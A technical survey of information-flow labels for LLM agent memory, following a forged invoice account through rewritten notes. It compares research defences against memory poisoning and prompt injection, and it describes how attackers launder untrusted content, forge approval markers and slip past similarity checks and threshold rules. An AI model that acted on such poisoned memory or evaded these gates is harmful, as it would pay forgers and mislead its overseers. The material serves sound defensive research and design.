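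A memory store can create false agreement even without an attacker. If an agent mentions one invoice in three notes over a month, a later search may return all three. They look like three sources to the model, but their parent links lead back to one email. Code should therefore count original documents, not notes. That count is still only an upper limit on the number of independent sources, because the same forger may have sent more than one email.

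Agreement can also help show that a claim is true, but it doesn't give the claim authority. A firm may still decide that, for example, an email plus a phone call to a number already on file is enough for approval. This rule is legitimate, but a person or policy code should apply it and record the approval. The combining step should leave the label at 0.

### Entries that belong to different people

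A confidentiality level doesn't show whose information it protects. Ana's salary and Ben's sick note might both have the level "internal". Their combined level is also internal, so a gate that checks only the level could show a summary of both to Ana or Ben.

The label therefore needs to include the owners of the data. Zhang joins the identities of tenants (separate customers of one system) and users whenever data mixes. FlowSeal, presented in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026), takes the owner of each private record from the underlying system, for example from an email's sender or a document's access list. As with the reader lists of Costa and colleagues, a summary of two records may go only to recipients permitted for both.

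When labels include owners, the timing of the gate's check matters more. An untrusted entry does harm when the agent acts on it, so the gate can check the label at the tool call, but a private entry can do harm as soon as the agent replies to the wrong person. If the agent is working for Ana, the search should leave out anything she isn't allowed to read, and the software should treat the reply as a release. SPA applies this kind of check to what it displays to the user and replaces forbidden items with a marker.

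Shim and colleagues also show that private information can leak without appearing in any message. In one of their attacks, an outsider asks the agent to clean up a shared list that mixes true and invented facts about a person. The agent deletes the invented ones, and the remaining entries reveal the truth. Matching the arguments of the delete calls to their sources would find only text that the outsider supplied. It would again miss why the agent chose those values, which here depended on private information.

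When an agent retrieves several memories together, FlowSeal uses a separate model call to compare the agent's proposed action with every private record it has read, and to permit or block the action. Across three benchmarks, between 0% and 3.3% of private items leaked, and the agent completed 72.4% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. The guarantee depends on the model that makes this comparison, and Shim and colleagues did not test prompt injection.

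### Dropping the labels of inputs that had no influence

A model's output often depends on only some of the retrieved entries. If software could tell which entries had no influence on an output, it could leave them out when combining labels.

Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that first finds the messages that influenced the model's response, then has the model write the response again with only those messages in the context. The second response is about as useful as the first and can have a less restrictive label. Costa and colleagues say their own framework could include the method, but they left it out for simplicity.

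The second step works like rerunning an extraction without the invoice. If the analysis wrongly clears an untrusted email, the worst result is usually a less useful answer, because the email's text is no longer in the context. The choice of which messages to keep still depends on all of them, but an attacker can do far less by influencing that choice than by influencing the text of the response.

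Other methods skip the rewriting and rely on measuring influence. *GIF* (2026) describes one that slightly changes the model's internal representation of each part of the input and measures how much the model's prediction shifts. If changing a part barely shifts the prediction, the method treats that part as carrying little information.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, who are a different group from the one behind the memory firewall, found two weaknesses in such measurements:

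- **Confident outputs.** The measured effect shrinks with the probability that the model leaves for other tokens. If the model copies an account number with 99% confidence, the signal falls to about a hundredth, although the copied entry decided the output completely. For about one in five outputs, the model Qwen3-8B left less than 1% for other tokens.
- **Repeated content.** A simpler test removes one input and looks for a change in the output. If the same fact appears in another entry, nothing changes, and the test concludes that the removed entry didn't matter. When the experimenters put two more copies of a value in the prompt, this test became little better than guessing on some models.

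Memory makes both cases common. Agents copy exact values from notes, and stores collect several notes on the same fact.

Sightline measures attention instead, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information from one part of its input to another. Xu, Li and colleagues prove that, for small changes, an input can affect the output only through attention. But a model also attends to text it doesn't use, so they trained a classifier on labelled examples to identify the text that influences the output. They set its threshold so that it misses at most a chosen share of real influences on average. Sightline needs one extra pass through the model, which took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call.

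The experimenters tested Sightline on 120 tool-call steps from runs in which a Qwen3-8B agent was under attack on AgentDojo. With a target of 5% missed influences, Sightline removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels, and its miss rate over the runs was 3.9%. The best of seven other methods removed 38.3%. When the experimenters added a rule that blocks sensitive calls with untrusted labels, none of 34 attack calls got through. With so few calls, the true rate of attack calls getting through could still be as high as about 8%, assuming the calls were independent.

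The 3.9% miss rate is an average, and it holds only if later cases resemble those used to set the threshold. Attackers choose their text, so their cases may differ, and someone who deliberately looks for inputs that Sightline misses could push the rate above 3.9%.

A missed input affects one tool call in a single run, but in a memory store the mistake lasts. Suppose the agent writes 1,000 notes, each influenced by one untrusted entry. At a miss rate of 3.9%, about 39 of these notes get a label that is too trusted. Every later search that returns one of them passes the mistake on, because the combining rule treats the stored label as correct. If the store held only these 1,000 notes, a search for ten would include at least one wrongly trusted note 33% of the time.

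For this reason, Zhang takes the opposite position in *Agent libOS*, which keeps an input's label even when the model seems not to have used that input. If private data has to go somewhere its label doesn't normally allow, a person approves that one transfer and the label doesn't change.

A builder can reasonably combine the two approaches. Influence measurements can help the builder choose which refusals to show the user first, or support low-risk actions within a single run. When the agent saves a note, the store should keep the full combined label unless the model rewrote the note without the untrusted entries as input. Whenever the software drops an input's label, it should keep the input in the list of parents, marked as judged to have no influence, so that the firm can find the affected notes if the judgement turns out to be wrong.

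## Carrying labels through notes rewritten over many sessions

A note's provenance label has to stay correct each time an agent rewrites the note, which happens often. For example, a nightly job may merge duplicates, and compaction replaces a conversation with a summary. Each rewrite produces a new note, and the store has to compute that note's label from everything the model read while writing it.

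### The forged account after four rewrites

Suppose the small firm's agent stores the supplier note and then rewrites it four times over the next few weeks. F stands for the forged account.

| Step | Note | What the model read | Wording about the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplier note | User's message (2), accounting record (1), emailed invoice (0) | "Account on the latest invoice: F" |
| 2 | Supplier directory | Supplier note, two notes from the accounting system (1, 1) | "Account: F" |
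| 3 | Payment guide | Directory, user's remark that the firm pays on the last Friday (2) | "Pay F on the last Friday" |
| 4 | Month-end checklist | Payment guide, user's list of monthly suppliers (2) | "Last Friday: F" |
| 5 | Reminder | Checklist, user's request for shorter reminders (2) | "Usual month-end payment to F" |

The wording stops mentioning an invoice at step 2. By step 5, the model has read only a checklist the agent wrote and a request the user typed, so neither the note nor its direct parents mention an email.

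The store does not have to trace F back to the email at every step if each note takes the lowest integrity among its direct parents. Step 1 gives min(2, 1, 0) = 0, step 2 gives min(0, 1, 1) = 0, and each later step gives min(0, 2) = 0. Biba proved this property for the low-water mark. But one wrong label can break it. If faulty merge code gives the directory a 1, the payment guide gets min(1, 2) = 1, and so does every note after it. The reminder would then meet the firm's payment rule, which requires at least 1.

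### Strict inheritance

Hu and colleagues build ClawMMU around this rule and extend it to other fields. A derived note gets the lowest authority among its inputs, and its list of origins includes all of them. The agent may use the note only where it may use every input.

The ClawMMU paper identifies the rule as Biba's low-water mark, but adds the model itself as an input with the lowest authority. The older operating systems it compares with ClawMMU did not need this addition, because no untrusted model produced their derived data.

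This addition does not change F, because all five notes have an integrity of 0 anyway. But every unapproved note the model writes has the same level, so the level no longer distinguishes good sources from bad ones, and an investigator has to look at the list of origins.

The rule for scope can also make a note useless. If the agent combines an entry limited to supplier tasks with one limited to hiring tasks into a single note, it can use that note only in tasks that count as both, and there may be none. Later rewrites can narrow the scope further but never widen it.

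*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a second strict rule. Once the model has read attacker-controlled or externally supplied content, everything it writes counts as tainted, including startup files and messages to other agents. Only a procedure outside the model can clear the taint. Unlike ClawMMU, this rule does not treat the model as untrusted from the start, so a summary the model writes in a clean context keeps the trust level of its sources.

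The same design exempts "opaque reads", in which a trusted program reads a file without showing its contents to the model. For example, such a program could archive the forged invoice without tainting the agent's context.

### Weighted lineage

Strict rules taint a note even when the untrusted content had nothing to do with it. MemLineage, the design by Ouyang and Hou, tries to avoid this. Its lineage graph has an edge from entry *p* to note *c* if *p* was in the model's context when the agent wrote *c*. Each edge has a weight *w* between 0 and 1 that estimates how much *p* influenced *c*. Only parents whose weight exceeds a threshold τ (tau) affect the label:

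integrity(c) = min { integrity(p) : p is a parent of c and w(p, c) > τ }

The riskiest parent above the threshold therefore sets the label.

Suppose the invoice is in the context when the user remarks that the firm pays on the last Friday, and the agent stores the remark as a note. If the invoice gets a weight of 0.05 and the threshold is 0.30, the note keeps the user's level. Strict inheritance would give the note level 0.

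Ouyang and Hou describe three ways to set the weights:

- Every parent in the context gets a weight of 1.
- A second language model scores each parent.
- The software reads the weights from the model's attention, which requires a model with open weights.

They prove a theorem called Untrusted-Path Persistence. If a path leads from an untrusted entry to a note, and every edge on the path has a weight above the threshold, the note is untrusted too. The proof is by induction on the number of edges:

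1. With no edges, the note is the untrusted entry itself.
2. Suppose the claim holds for every path of k − 1 edges. Then the second-to-last note on a path of k edges is untrusted. The last edge is above the threshold, so this note is among the parents over which the rule takes the minimum. The last note therefore cannot have a higher integrity.

The theorem holds however the software chose the weights, so it doesn't guarantee that an influential parent will get a high weight. It also doesn't guarantee that the store has recorded the edge at all. If the harness leaves the checklist out of the reminder's parents, there is no path and the theorem doesn't apply.

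A builder should implement the equation rather than the paper's list of goals, because one of the goals contradicts the theorem. According to that goal, a note with an external ancestor cannot appear trusted "unless every step" from that ancestor passes the threshold. Under the theorem, the note must stay untrusted in exactly that case.

There is also little evidence of how well a model would set the weights. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* lists language models' inability to reliably tell which source content came from, when several sources share a context, as a basic weakness. Comparing one finished note with one candidate parent may be easier, but Ouyang and Hou did not measure this. Their main tests give every parent a weight of 1, which amounts to the plain minimum rule, and their threshold experiments use a scripted judge that returns preset weights. They leave the attention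 method for later work.

### One weak edge breaks the chain

In one of these experiments, the first edge has a weight of 0.9 and each later edge has 0.7 times the weight of the one before. For the forged account, this gives:

| Step | Weight of the edge that carries F | Label at τ = 0.10 | Label at τ = 0.30 | Label at τ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supplier note | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Directory | 0.63 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
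| 3. Payment guide | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4. Checklist | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5. Reminder | 0.22 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The table assumes that the other parents always exceed the threshold. At τ = 0.30, the checklist drops out of the calculation for the reminder, leaving the user's request for shorter reminders as the only parent. The reminder therefore gets the user's level of trust even though it still contains F. Later edges can't repair this, because a strong edge from a wrongly trusted note passes on the wrong label.

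A higher threshold therefore makes the protection weaker. If every edge has a weight of 1 and the threshold is also 1, no parent exceeds the threshold and the tracking is off.

The highest safe threshold depends on the longest chain the store will contain. Ouyang and Hou tested seven thresholds and four chain lengths, but some of the ceilings in their text don't match their own results:

| Edges in the chain | Label survives if τ is below | Highest tested τ at which it survived | Ceiling given in the text |
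|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.50 | None |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.10 in one place, "below 0.10" in another |

The text also states that any threshold above 0.30 loses the label at five edges, but their results show that any threshold from 0.22 upwards loses it. These errors don't change the practical advice, since 0.10 was safe at every length they tested. But 0.10 fails at longer lengths, because under the same schedule the eighth edge has a weight of 0.07 and the label disappears there. If weights keep falling by a constant factor, every threshold above zero fails at some length.

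A real judge may not follow this schedule, since it compares each note only with its direct parents. If each rewrite copies F exactly, every edge might get a high weight, and the risk is then occasionally missing a real influence. If a method misses 3.9% of real influences, as Sightline did on average, and the misses are independent, a chain of five edges loses its label about 18% of the time (1 − 0.961⁵).

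### When the weights are low or missing

By default, MemLineage trusts a note when no parent exceeds the threshold, though a deployment can change this. Ouyang and Hou call the default the conservative choice because it avoids presuming an untrusted ancestor without evidence, but they acknowledge that it is the most permissive choice for the gate.

Making untrusted the default would not have stopped the payment to F, because the default applies only when every parent is weak, and the user's request for shorter reminders was still strong. An attacker can give a note the user's trust level if the invoice's weight is low and some trusted entry is in the context. In one of their checks, with a threshold of 0.30, a forbidden action got through when an external parent had a weight of 0.20 and trusted parents had high weights, but was blocked when the external weight was 0.50.

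For the same reason, it is unsafe for the software to return a low weight when the judge times out, although the paper describes this as triggering safety. The same passage treats a weight that silently drops to zero because of a programming error as a fault to avoid. A timeout should return a weight of 1, so that the parent counts. The drawback is that some harmless notes written during an outage are labeled untrusted.

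To stop an attacker from flooding the judge with text, the software gives it at most 20 candidate parents and only the first 2,000 bytes of each. The judge's input may therefore omit an account number that appears late in a long email. Any parent that the software truncates or leaves out should also get a weight of 1.

Ouyang and Hou also tested stricter settings against three tactics: leaving out the parent, pushing its weight below the threshold, and rewriting until the weight falls. Each tactic worked under the default settings but failed under a corresponding strict setting. Setting the threshold to zero, or lowering it for chains of several steps, kept all four legitimate workflows working. Refusing sensitive actions based on a memory without parents blocked one of the four, a reminder entered directly by the user. These are single runs with fixed weights, so they confirm the logic of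 the rules but don't measure error rates in use.

### How quickly untrusted labels spread

The safest threshold is zero, which for positive weights is the plain minimum rule again. The cost of that rule is label creep, and it is easy to estimate. Suppose a share u of the notes is untrusted, and the agent replaces the whole store with new notes, each made from n randomly chosen old ones. The untrusted share then becomes 1 − (1 − u)ⁿ, the same formula as for a search that returns n entries. If 5% of the notes are untrusted at the start:

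| Parents per note | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 19% | 34% | 56% |
| 3 | 14% | 37% | 75% | 98% |
| 5 | 23% | 72% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

With three parents per note, a note in the fourth generation descends from 3⁴ = 81 original notes, and the chance that all 81 are trusted is 0.95⁸¹, or about 2%. The number of parents is probably higher than three if the harness counts everything in the context, as a sound rule requires. If an agent loads ten notes before writing one, the chance that the new note descends from at least one untrusted original is 40% after one generation and over 99% after two.

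Real stores replace their notes gradually. If the agent keeps its old notes, each generation doubles the size of the store, and each new note has three parents, the untrusted share rises from 10% to 18%, 31% and then 49%. Notes on the same topic also tend to share sources, which slows the spread of the untrusted label to other topics. A builder can measure the real rate by recording each week what share of new notes has each label.

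The calculation doesn't apply to ClawMMU, where every note the model writes starts at the lowest level.

### A simulation of label creep

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates how labels spread when several agents work on one task. Each agent has its own tools, and some tool calls introduce a high-sensitivity label. An agent that receives labelled content keeps the label for the rest of the task. The simulation covers secrecy labels, but integrity labels spread the same way under the minimum rule.

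They measured lost usefulness as the share of tool calls that either introduce the high label or run in an agent that already has it. They compared several ways of connecting the agents against an ideal layout, in which agents communicate only where the task requires it. Most experiments used 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each, with up to 10,000 orderings per task.

When four of the 20 calls were sensitive, routing messages through a central agent lost about 5 percentage points more than the ideal, a layout with managers and a supervisor about 4 more, and a ring about 3 more. The agents that pass messages along pick up labels from content they don't need. Connecting every agent to every other matched the ideal but required the most connections to monitor.

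Spreading the same task over more agents also reduced the loss because each agent's context held fewer labels. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced it for every layout and number of agents.

Even the ideal layout could not prevent the loss, because if 10 of 20 calls introduce the label, at least half of the calls have it in any design. Gregory and colleagues conclude that a system also needs a controlled way to relax labels.

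The study is limited as evidence about memory. It used no language model, and its tasks are random graphs. A call with a high label counts as a loss even though a real policy might allow it. The agents keep their labels between the steps of one task to represent persistent memory, but there are no later sessions and no notes rewritten from other notes. The results therefore show which design changes reduce label creep, but not how much of it a particular memory store will have.

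### Ways to slow the spread

If the agent writes each new note from the three original records it needs, instead of from three summaries, the share of notes labeled untrusted stays at 14% no matter how many times it does this. The share stays low because each note draws on fewer sources. If a note needs all 81 originals, rereading them gives the same label as a chain of summaries. Direct connections helped in the simulation for a similar reason, since content no longer went through agents that had no use for it.

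Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested a memory built this way in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, although their aim was to stop agents from repeating their own mistakes. The store keeps records of past tasks and their outcomes. For each new task, the agent either uses some of these records directly or writes guidance from them and discards it afterwards. Across three benchmarks and three models, agents with this design completed 59.9% of tasks on average, compared with 53.5% for agents with a memory of past records alone and 49.0% for agents with a memory of stored summaries and rules. They also made the fewest model calls on average. When the researchers changed only whether the agent kept its guidance, discarding it was better in all four settings they tried, by 3.3 to 28 percentage points.

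These tests show that an agent can do without stored summaries, but they included no attacker and no labels, so they don't show that it is safer without them. Wang and colleagues also point out that bad guidance can return indirectly, because the store records the actions it shaped and the agent may later derive the same guidance from those records. For their analysis, they attach to each record the ids of the stored summaries that were in the context at the time, and they keep these ids even after deleting the summaries. A labelled store needs the same link, because the record of a task is a derived note and its label has to include everything the agent read during the task.

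The harness can store trusted and untrusted notes separately and consolidate each group on its own. A note written from both groups goes into the untrusted store. If the agent never mixes the groups, the untrusted share stays at 5%. If one new note in ten is written from three notes picked at random across both groups, the share reaches about 10% after four generations, compared with 98% in a single store. Separating the stores is similar to giving the sensitive tools to a few agents in the simulation.

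For the small firm, the directory and the payment guide would be in the trusted store. The consolidation job that writes them would never load the supplier note, because the invoice gave that note an integrity of 0. The agent could still look up F in the untrusted store and ask the user about it.

A consolidation job can give each note fewer parents by processing one topic at a time, loading only the notes it will merge, and starting each merge with an empty context. Merging pairs instead of groups of three reduces the share of notes labeled untrusted after four generations from 98% to 56%. But combining eight notes into one takes three rounds of pairs, and the final note gets the same label as it would from a single merge of all eight. Small merges therefore help only if the agent also combines fewer notes overall.

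When code copies a value into a new note, the value keeps its own label, however many times it is copied. Under ClawMMU, copying by code is the only one of these measures that preserves a level above the lowest without the owner's approval.

### Saving and restoring labels between sessions

NeuroTaint, the system in *Ghost in the Agent*, keeps the link to an untrusted source when a note is rewritten. It checks for the source's influence only when the agent makes a sensitive tool call, rather than at each rewrite.

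While the agent works, NeuroTaint builds a graph whose nodes are tool calls and memory operations. When the agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint stores the taint labels in the metadata beside the content. At the end of the session, it writes the graph and its list of labels to disk. It loads both in the next session, and when the agent retrieves the content, NeuroTaint restores the labels and links the content to its original source.

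Retrieval by itself raises no alarm. At a later sensitive call, NeuroTaint gathers every source that could have reached it and looks for traces in the call's arguments:

1. An exact match with a unique marker that the software added to the source text.
2. A partial match of the wording.
3. A similar meaning, compared with the whole source and then with short passages of it.

If it finds none, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call if the source had contained neutral content instead. This last step can catch content that changed the agent's decision without appearing in the call.

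The benchmark, TaintBench, has 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, untrusted content is meant to reach or influence a sensitive call. NeuroTaint detected 187 of these 200 cases and raised 16 false alarms in the other 200. It found all 60 cases where exact or partial wording survived, but only 75 of the 85 where mainly the meaning survived. Seven of its 13 misses involved several rounds of rewriting, and two involved content passing between sessions or agents. NeuroTaint did worst on Mem0, where it detected seven of ten cases.

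These results suggest that a similarity check gets less reliable as notes move further from their source, as the reminder about F would have. An account number is easier to check, since it has to survive exactly for the payment to reach the forger. A vaguer claim, such as that a supplier is reliable, may well keep its meaning while its similarity score falls below the threshold.

TaintBench labels each scenario by what it was designed to do, even if a given run goes differently. NeuroTaint's recall fell from 93.5% to 54.7% when Claude Opus 4.6 replaced GPT-4.1 mini as the agent. The researchers attribute this to the stronger model avoiding some of the sensitive calls, which left less to detect. The choice of frameworks may also explain part of the large gap between NeuroTaint and Fides. Fides detected nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses.

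NeuroTaint audits runs only after they finish, taking about 0.25 seconds per execution unit. A gate can block a payment by using the same storage method with a simpler rule. It restores the labels on retrieval and refuses the call if any source of the argument has too low a level.

### Whether taint should fade

Label creep is one reason to consider letting an untrusted label weaken with each rewrite, or after a certain time. Influence often does weaken, and a web page that was one of 81 distant ancestors of a note probably had little effect on it. Also, if 98% of a store is untrusted, the gate refuses almost everything, and users may start approving requests without reading them. A rule that sometimes clears a label wrongly could then be safer in practice than a strict rule that people have learned to ignore.

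MemLineage already behaves this way with falling weights and a threshold of 0.30, since the untrusted label disappears at the fifth step. A store that consolidates every night would clear F within a week. According to *TraceLab*, coding sessions that compact their context do so 3.7 times on average, so two such sessions would usually be enough to do the same.

The main argument against fading is that rewriting doesn't make a specific value less dangerous, so F is as dangerous in the reminder as it was in the invoice. An attacker can also plan around the rule by waiting if taint fades with time, or by causing extra rewrites if it fades with distance.

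A summary can also pass an inspection of its text and still influence what an agent writes later. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), agents summarised conversations that contained toxic messages, and a classifier rated at least 99% of the stored summaries clean across six thresholds from 0.03 to 0.5. Yet agents that read these summaries wrote substantially more toxic replies than agents that read matched neutral ones. These experiments tested hostile tone, which is different from a forged account.

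When a label fades, the note's trust level also rises without anyone's approval. If the firm decides that a note has become safe, it should record an approval for that note, so that an investigator can later see who decided and why.

Notes can safely expire with age, because expiry removes a note from use and never makes it more trusted. Expiry also slows label creep, because expired notes can't become parents of new ones. The firm can review notes with close untrusted ancestors first and those with only remote ones last.

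Confidentiality is different because some secrets have a natural end date. A price list may be internal until the firm publishes it on 1 November. The owner can set that date in advance, and code can lower the secrecy label then. The date has to be attached to the original entry, because a summary that combines the price list with salaries has to stay internal after 1 November. The store can therefore recompute the summary's label from all its sources instead of lowering it directly.

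## Raising a label after the content has been approved

The combining rule can lower a stored label but never raise one. As an agent keeps rewriting its notes, more of them end up at the lowest level and the gate refuses more of the agent's work. Outside content also keeps its low label even when it turns out to be right. If a second supplier really does change banks and emails the firm its new account, G, the gate refuses payments to G this month and every month after, so somebody has to pay by hand or switch the gate off.

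Two experiments show how much legitimate work depends on being able to raise a label. Yedidel Louck's paper *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* tests a defence called TMA-NM with eight language models. Without the mechanism that lets outside information gain authority, the defence still stopped every attack, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. In synthetic tests by Xu and colleagues, a gate without reliable provenance information stopped all 60 attacks but also refused all 24 legitimate actions.

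The safe way up is an endorsement, a recorded event that raises the trust label of particular content. For G, the event might contain:

| Field | Example | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Account G, every digit | The agent could pay a different account |
| Source entry | The supplier's email | Nobody could find the approval if the email proves false |
| Person | Ana, who handles payments | Anyone's approval would count |
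| Purpose | Payment tool, this supplier | G could receive another supplier's money |
| Limit | One payment of 4,200 euros | One click would cover any later amount |
| Valid until | 9 October 2026, 17:00 | The agent could use a stale approval |

The platform should write this event when Ana presses a button on an approval screen that the harness draws. A "yes" typed into the chat is weaker evidence, because the agent chose the wording of the question and the software can't tell exactly which text Ana meant to approve.

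### A new entry for the approved text

In *PerMIT*, no operation changes the label of an existing entry. The model that plans the task doesn't see untrusted text. It holds a handle, an opaque name for the text, much like the variables in Fides. To pay G, the system goes through four steps:

1. The agent calls the payment tool with the handle as the account.
2. The harness looks up the text and shows Ana the exact characters, the tool, her original instruction and the source. It keeps facts it has established itself, such as the channel, apart from claims in the source text.
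3. If Ana accepts, the harness copies the displayed characters into a new entry, labels it "confirmed" and limits its use in sensitive calls to the payment tool.
4. The payment goes through with those characters. The email stays in the store, still untrusted.

Raising the label on the email would also apply the higher label to everything else in it, such as a sentence about new payment terms. Because entries never change, an attacker can't alter the text after Ana sees it and before the tool uses it.

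Ana can instead approve text for reading only. The agent may then read the copy but can't use it to justify a sensitive call. But PerMIT's basic rules let the agent put text it has read into less sensitive tools, such as a web search. Approving a private document for reading could therefore leak its contents outside the firm, unless the builder turns on an optional check for those tools.

An approval in PerMIT applies to an exact value for a named tool and does not expire. It is not tied to the task, the purpose or the other arguments of the call. Once Ana has accepted G for one payment, the agent can use G as the account in any later payment, for any supplier, without asking her about G again. The gate still checks the amount and the other arguments, each of which Ana must have typed or accepted for the payment tool. PerMIT lists expiring approvals as a future extension that its proofs do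 not cover.

### What PerMIT's theorems prove

PerMIT presents two theorems checked in Lean 4, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof. One of them, Action Integrity, states that every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either a value the user typed or a value the user accepted, character for character, for that tool. This holds for runs of any length, whatever the agent's model does and whatever an attacker writes.

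The theorem assumes that labels come from the true source, that entries never change and that the approval screen shows what the tool will receive. It also assumes that a user who accepts a value intends it for that tool. If Ana accepts the forged account F, the payment to the forger satisfies the theorem.

Accepting typed values without a prompt can also be risky. In PerMIT's worked example, an email address in a sentence the user typed goes through without a prompt. By the same rule, if a user asks "did we ever pay F?", the agent could apparently use F as the account in a payment without a prompt for F. An optional setting limits typed values to particular tools.

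The other theorem, Reasoning Integrity, compares two runs in which the user types the same things, the model makes the same random choices and only the untrusted content differs. If the user sees the same screens and makes the same decisions in both runs, the agent takes the same steps and gives the same replies. An attacker who changes the agent's behaviour must therefore change the log of what the user saw. The theorem doesn't cover differences in timing or a compromised harness.

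The Lean proofs cover one user and one store. They don't cover approvals shared between users, and they can't show that a product's code matches the model.

The team also tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which a planted instruction lies dormant until a later session. With language models making the approval decisions, no attack succeeded on any of four agent models. But even with a gate that accepted every request, only 10% of attacks succeeded on two of the models and none on the other two, so the approvers had few attacks to stop.

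### Authority that an attacker cannot raise

Louck starts from three ways to make untrusted content look better than it is. The attacker can have the agent summarise it, get a trusted tool to repeat it, or plant several copies so that sources appear to agree. Let D(x) be the label that a defence gives to entry x, and let τ (tau) be any sequence of these moves. The defence is non-malleable if, for every x and every τ,

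D(τ(x)) ≤ D(x)

A defence is malleable if some sequence of operations can raise a label without consent from the user or a trusted party. For example, a defence that judges notes by their wording is malleable, because a tidy summary of a forged invoice looks safer than the invoice. In Louck's tests, attacks using laundered content succeeded 68% of the time both against such a defence and with no defence. They never succeeded against TMA-NM.

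The combining rule meets this definition as long as the store records every parent and every input to a tool. In Louck's tests, a lineage defence that trusts a note when the link to its source is missing, as MemLineage does by default, let through 78% of the summarising attacks. Refusing such notes reduced this to zero, but 74% of attacks through a trusted tool's output still succeeded, because the defence labelled the output by the tool and ignored the tool's inputs.

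Non-malleability permits a label to rise, but only by means that the attacker doesn't control. TMA-NM takes this from earlier research on information flow, which requires that only a party already trusted for the content may vouch for it. If an untrusted entry supplied the account for a payment, the gate allows the payment in two cases:

- At least two independent trusted parties confirm the account.
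- The user has just authorised this exact payment.

The user's authorisation is a single-use token that records the tool, account, amount, time and a nonce (a number the system never reuses). If any of these differs when the payment goes out, the token is void. This prevents replay and stops software from swapping the account after Ana has approved.

TMA-NM has less formal backing than PerMIT's single-user core. Louck had a program check all 3,270 reachable states of a model with three entries and at most two sessions, then argued, partly by hand, that the result extends to larger systems.

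The gate is also risky because it allows the payment by default if it finds no untrusted entries that supplied the value. In one of Louck's studies, it looked for these entries by comparing text, and Louck acknowledges that an attacker could evade the comparison by disguising the value. A safer gate refuses a value whose source it can't identify.

### What one approval covers

In Xu and colleagues' memory firewall, an approval covers only actions with the same user, target, class of risk and scope. Emails and payments belong to different classes, so Ana's permission to email a supplier can't authorise a payment to it. The scope can include an expiry date or a maximum amount. In the experiments, a confirmation was either present or absent, so these limits were not tested.

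Zhang's *Agent libOS* restricts approval to transfer secret data just as tightly. Each approval applies only to a specific sending process, destination, piece of data and set of source versions, and it can be used only once.

| | What the user approves | Amount limit | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerMIT | A value for one tool | No | Unlimited with that tool |
| Memory firewall | A target for one class of risk | Possible, untested | Within the scope |
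| TMA-NM | One complete action | Yes, the exact amount | None |
| *Agent libOS* | One transfer of secret data | Does not apply | None |

Zhang also treats secrecy and trust separately. Permission to send an untrusted document to an outsider doesn't make the document more reliable. In addition, no approval can grant a permission that the agent itself lacks.

The small firm should treat approving one payment and putting an account on file as separate decisions, and the screen should show Ana which one she is making. If every payment needed its own approval, a firm that pays 40 suppliers every month would get 480 prompts a year. If Ana instead puts each account on file for twelve months, for one supplier and up to the usual amount, she approves 40 accounts and is then prompted only for exceptions. Putting an account on file should require a stricter check, such as a call to a phone number the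 firm already had.

Approving a summary must not raise the labels of its sources. Suppose Ana approves "Second supplier: account G, thirty days". The source email may also contain a new phone number that the summary left out, so the email's label must stay at 0. PerMIT's copying ensures this. But when two trusted parties confirm a value, TMA-NM's published procedure raises the label of every retrieved untrusted entry that suggested it. If one of those entries is the whole email, the phone number gains authority along with the account. Storing one fact per entry avoids this problem.

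Approving each part of an action separately doesn't approve the whole action. In PerMIT, the agent can combine an account that a user accepted for one supplier with an amount she accepted for another, and the paper acknowledges that nobody reviews the combination. A payment screen should therefore show the supplier, account, amount and date together.

### Prompts that people stop reading

All these designs depend on someone reading the approval prompt carefully. Xu and colleagues didn't measure how approval fatigue develops, and the PerMIT team leaves human effort to a separate study. On harmless tasks with three agent models, PerMIT showed between 0.82 and 1.04 prompts per task. Someone who gives an agent 30 tasks a day would therefore see roughly 25 to 31 prompts, and few people would read the later ones as carefully as the first.

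The most reliable way to reduce fatigue is to ask less often. The firm's rule requires no prompt for a value that the user typed or that code copied from the accounting system. A language model can screen requests, but in the same tests, models acting as approvers rejected 8% to 32% of harmless requests. For payments, such a model could add a warning or refuse a request, but only a person could accept one.

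The approval screen can hide what the user is approving. A summary may omit the important line, and an account number shortened to its last four digits may match the attacker's. PerMIT shows the full text of what will reach the tool. It also shows shorter previews when the user has to choose between several entries, and these can come from a model that has read hostile text. A misleading preview can't change what the approval covers, but it may influence which entry the user chooses. Full text doesn't help much if it runs to three pages, so the user should approve short values wherever possible. Code can also add facts to the screen that the attacker doesn't control, such as "this account differs from the one the firm paid in September".

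PerMIT shows the user every value in a batch, and rejecting one cancels the whole call, but the values already accepted stay approved. If Ana accepts 39 accounts and cancels at the fortieth because something looks wrong, the first 39 remain approved for later payments.

### Forged approvals and false agreement

An attacker can write "Bank-confirmed" inside an invoice. Louck tested forged markers like this, written by an attacker who knew how TMA-NM worked. A language model that judged whether each memory looked malicious let 12.9% of these attacks through, while TMA-NM let none through because it never looks for signs of approval in the text. The memory firewall's results with forged confirmations showed that false entries in the approval record are more dangerous. The agent's own tools must therefore not be able to write to that record.

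No gate can detect that someone obtained a real approval by deception. A forger may phone Ana, claim to be the supplier and tell her to expect a prompt. Xu and colleagues exclude this case and leave it to the design of the approval screen and to checks on the user's identity. Calling the supplier back on the number on file would stop this forger, unless that number came from the same email.

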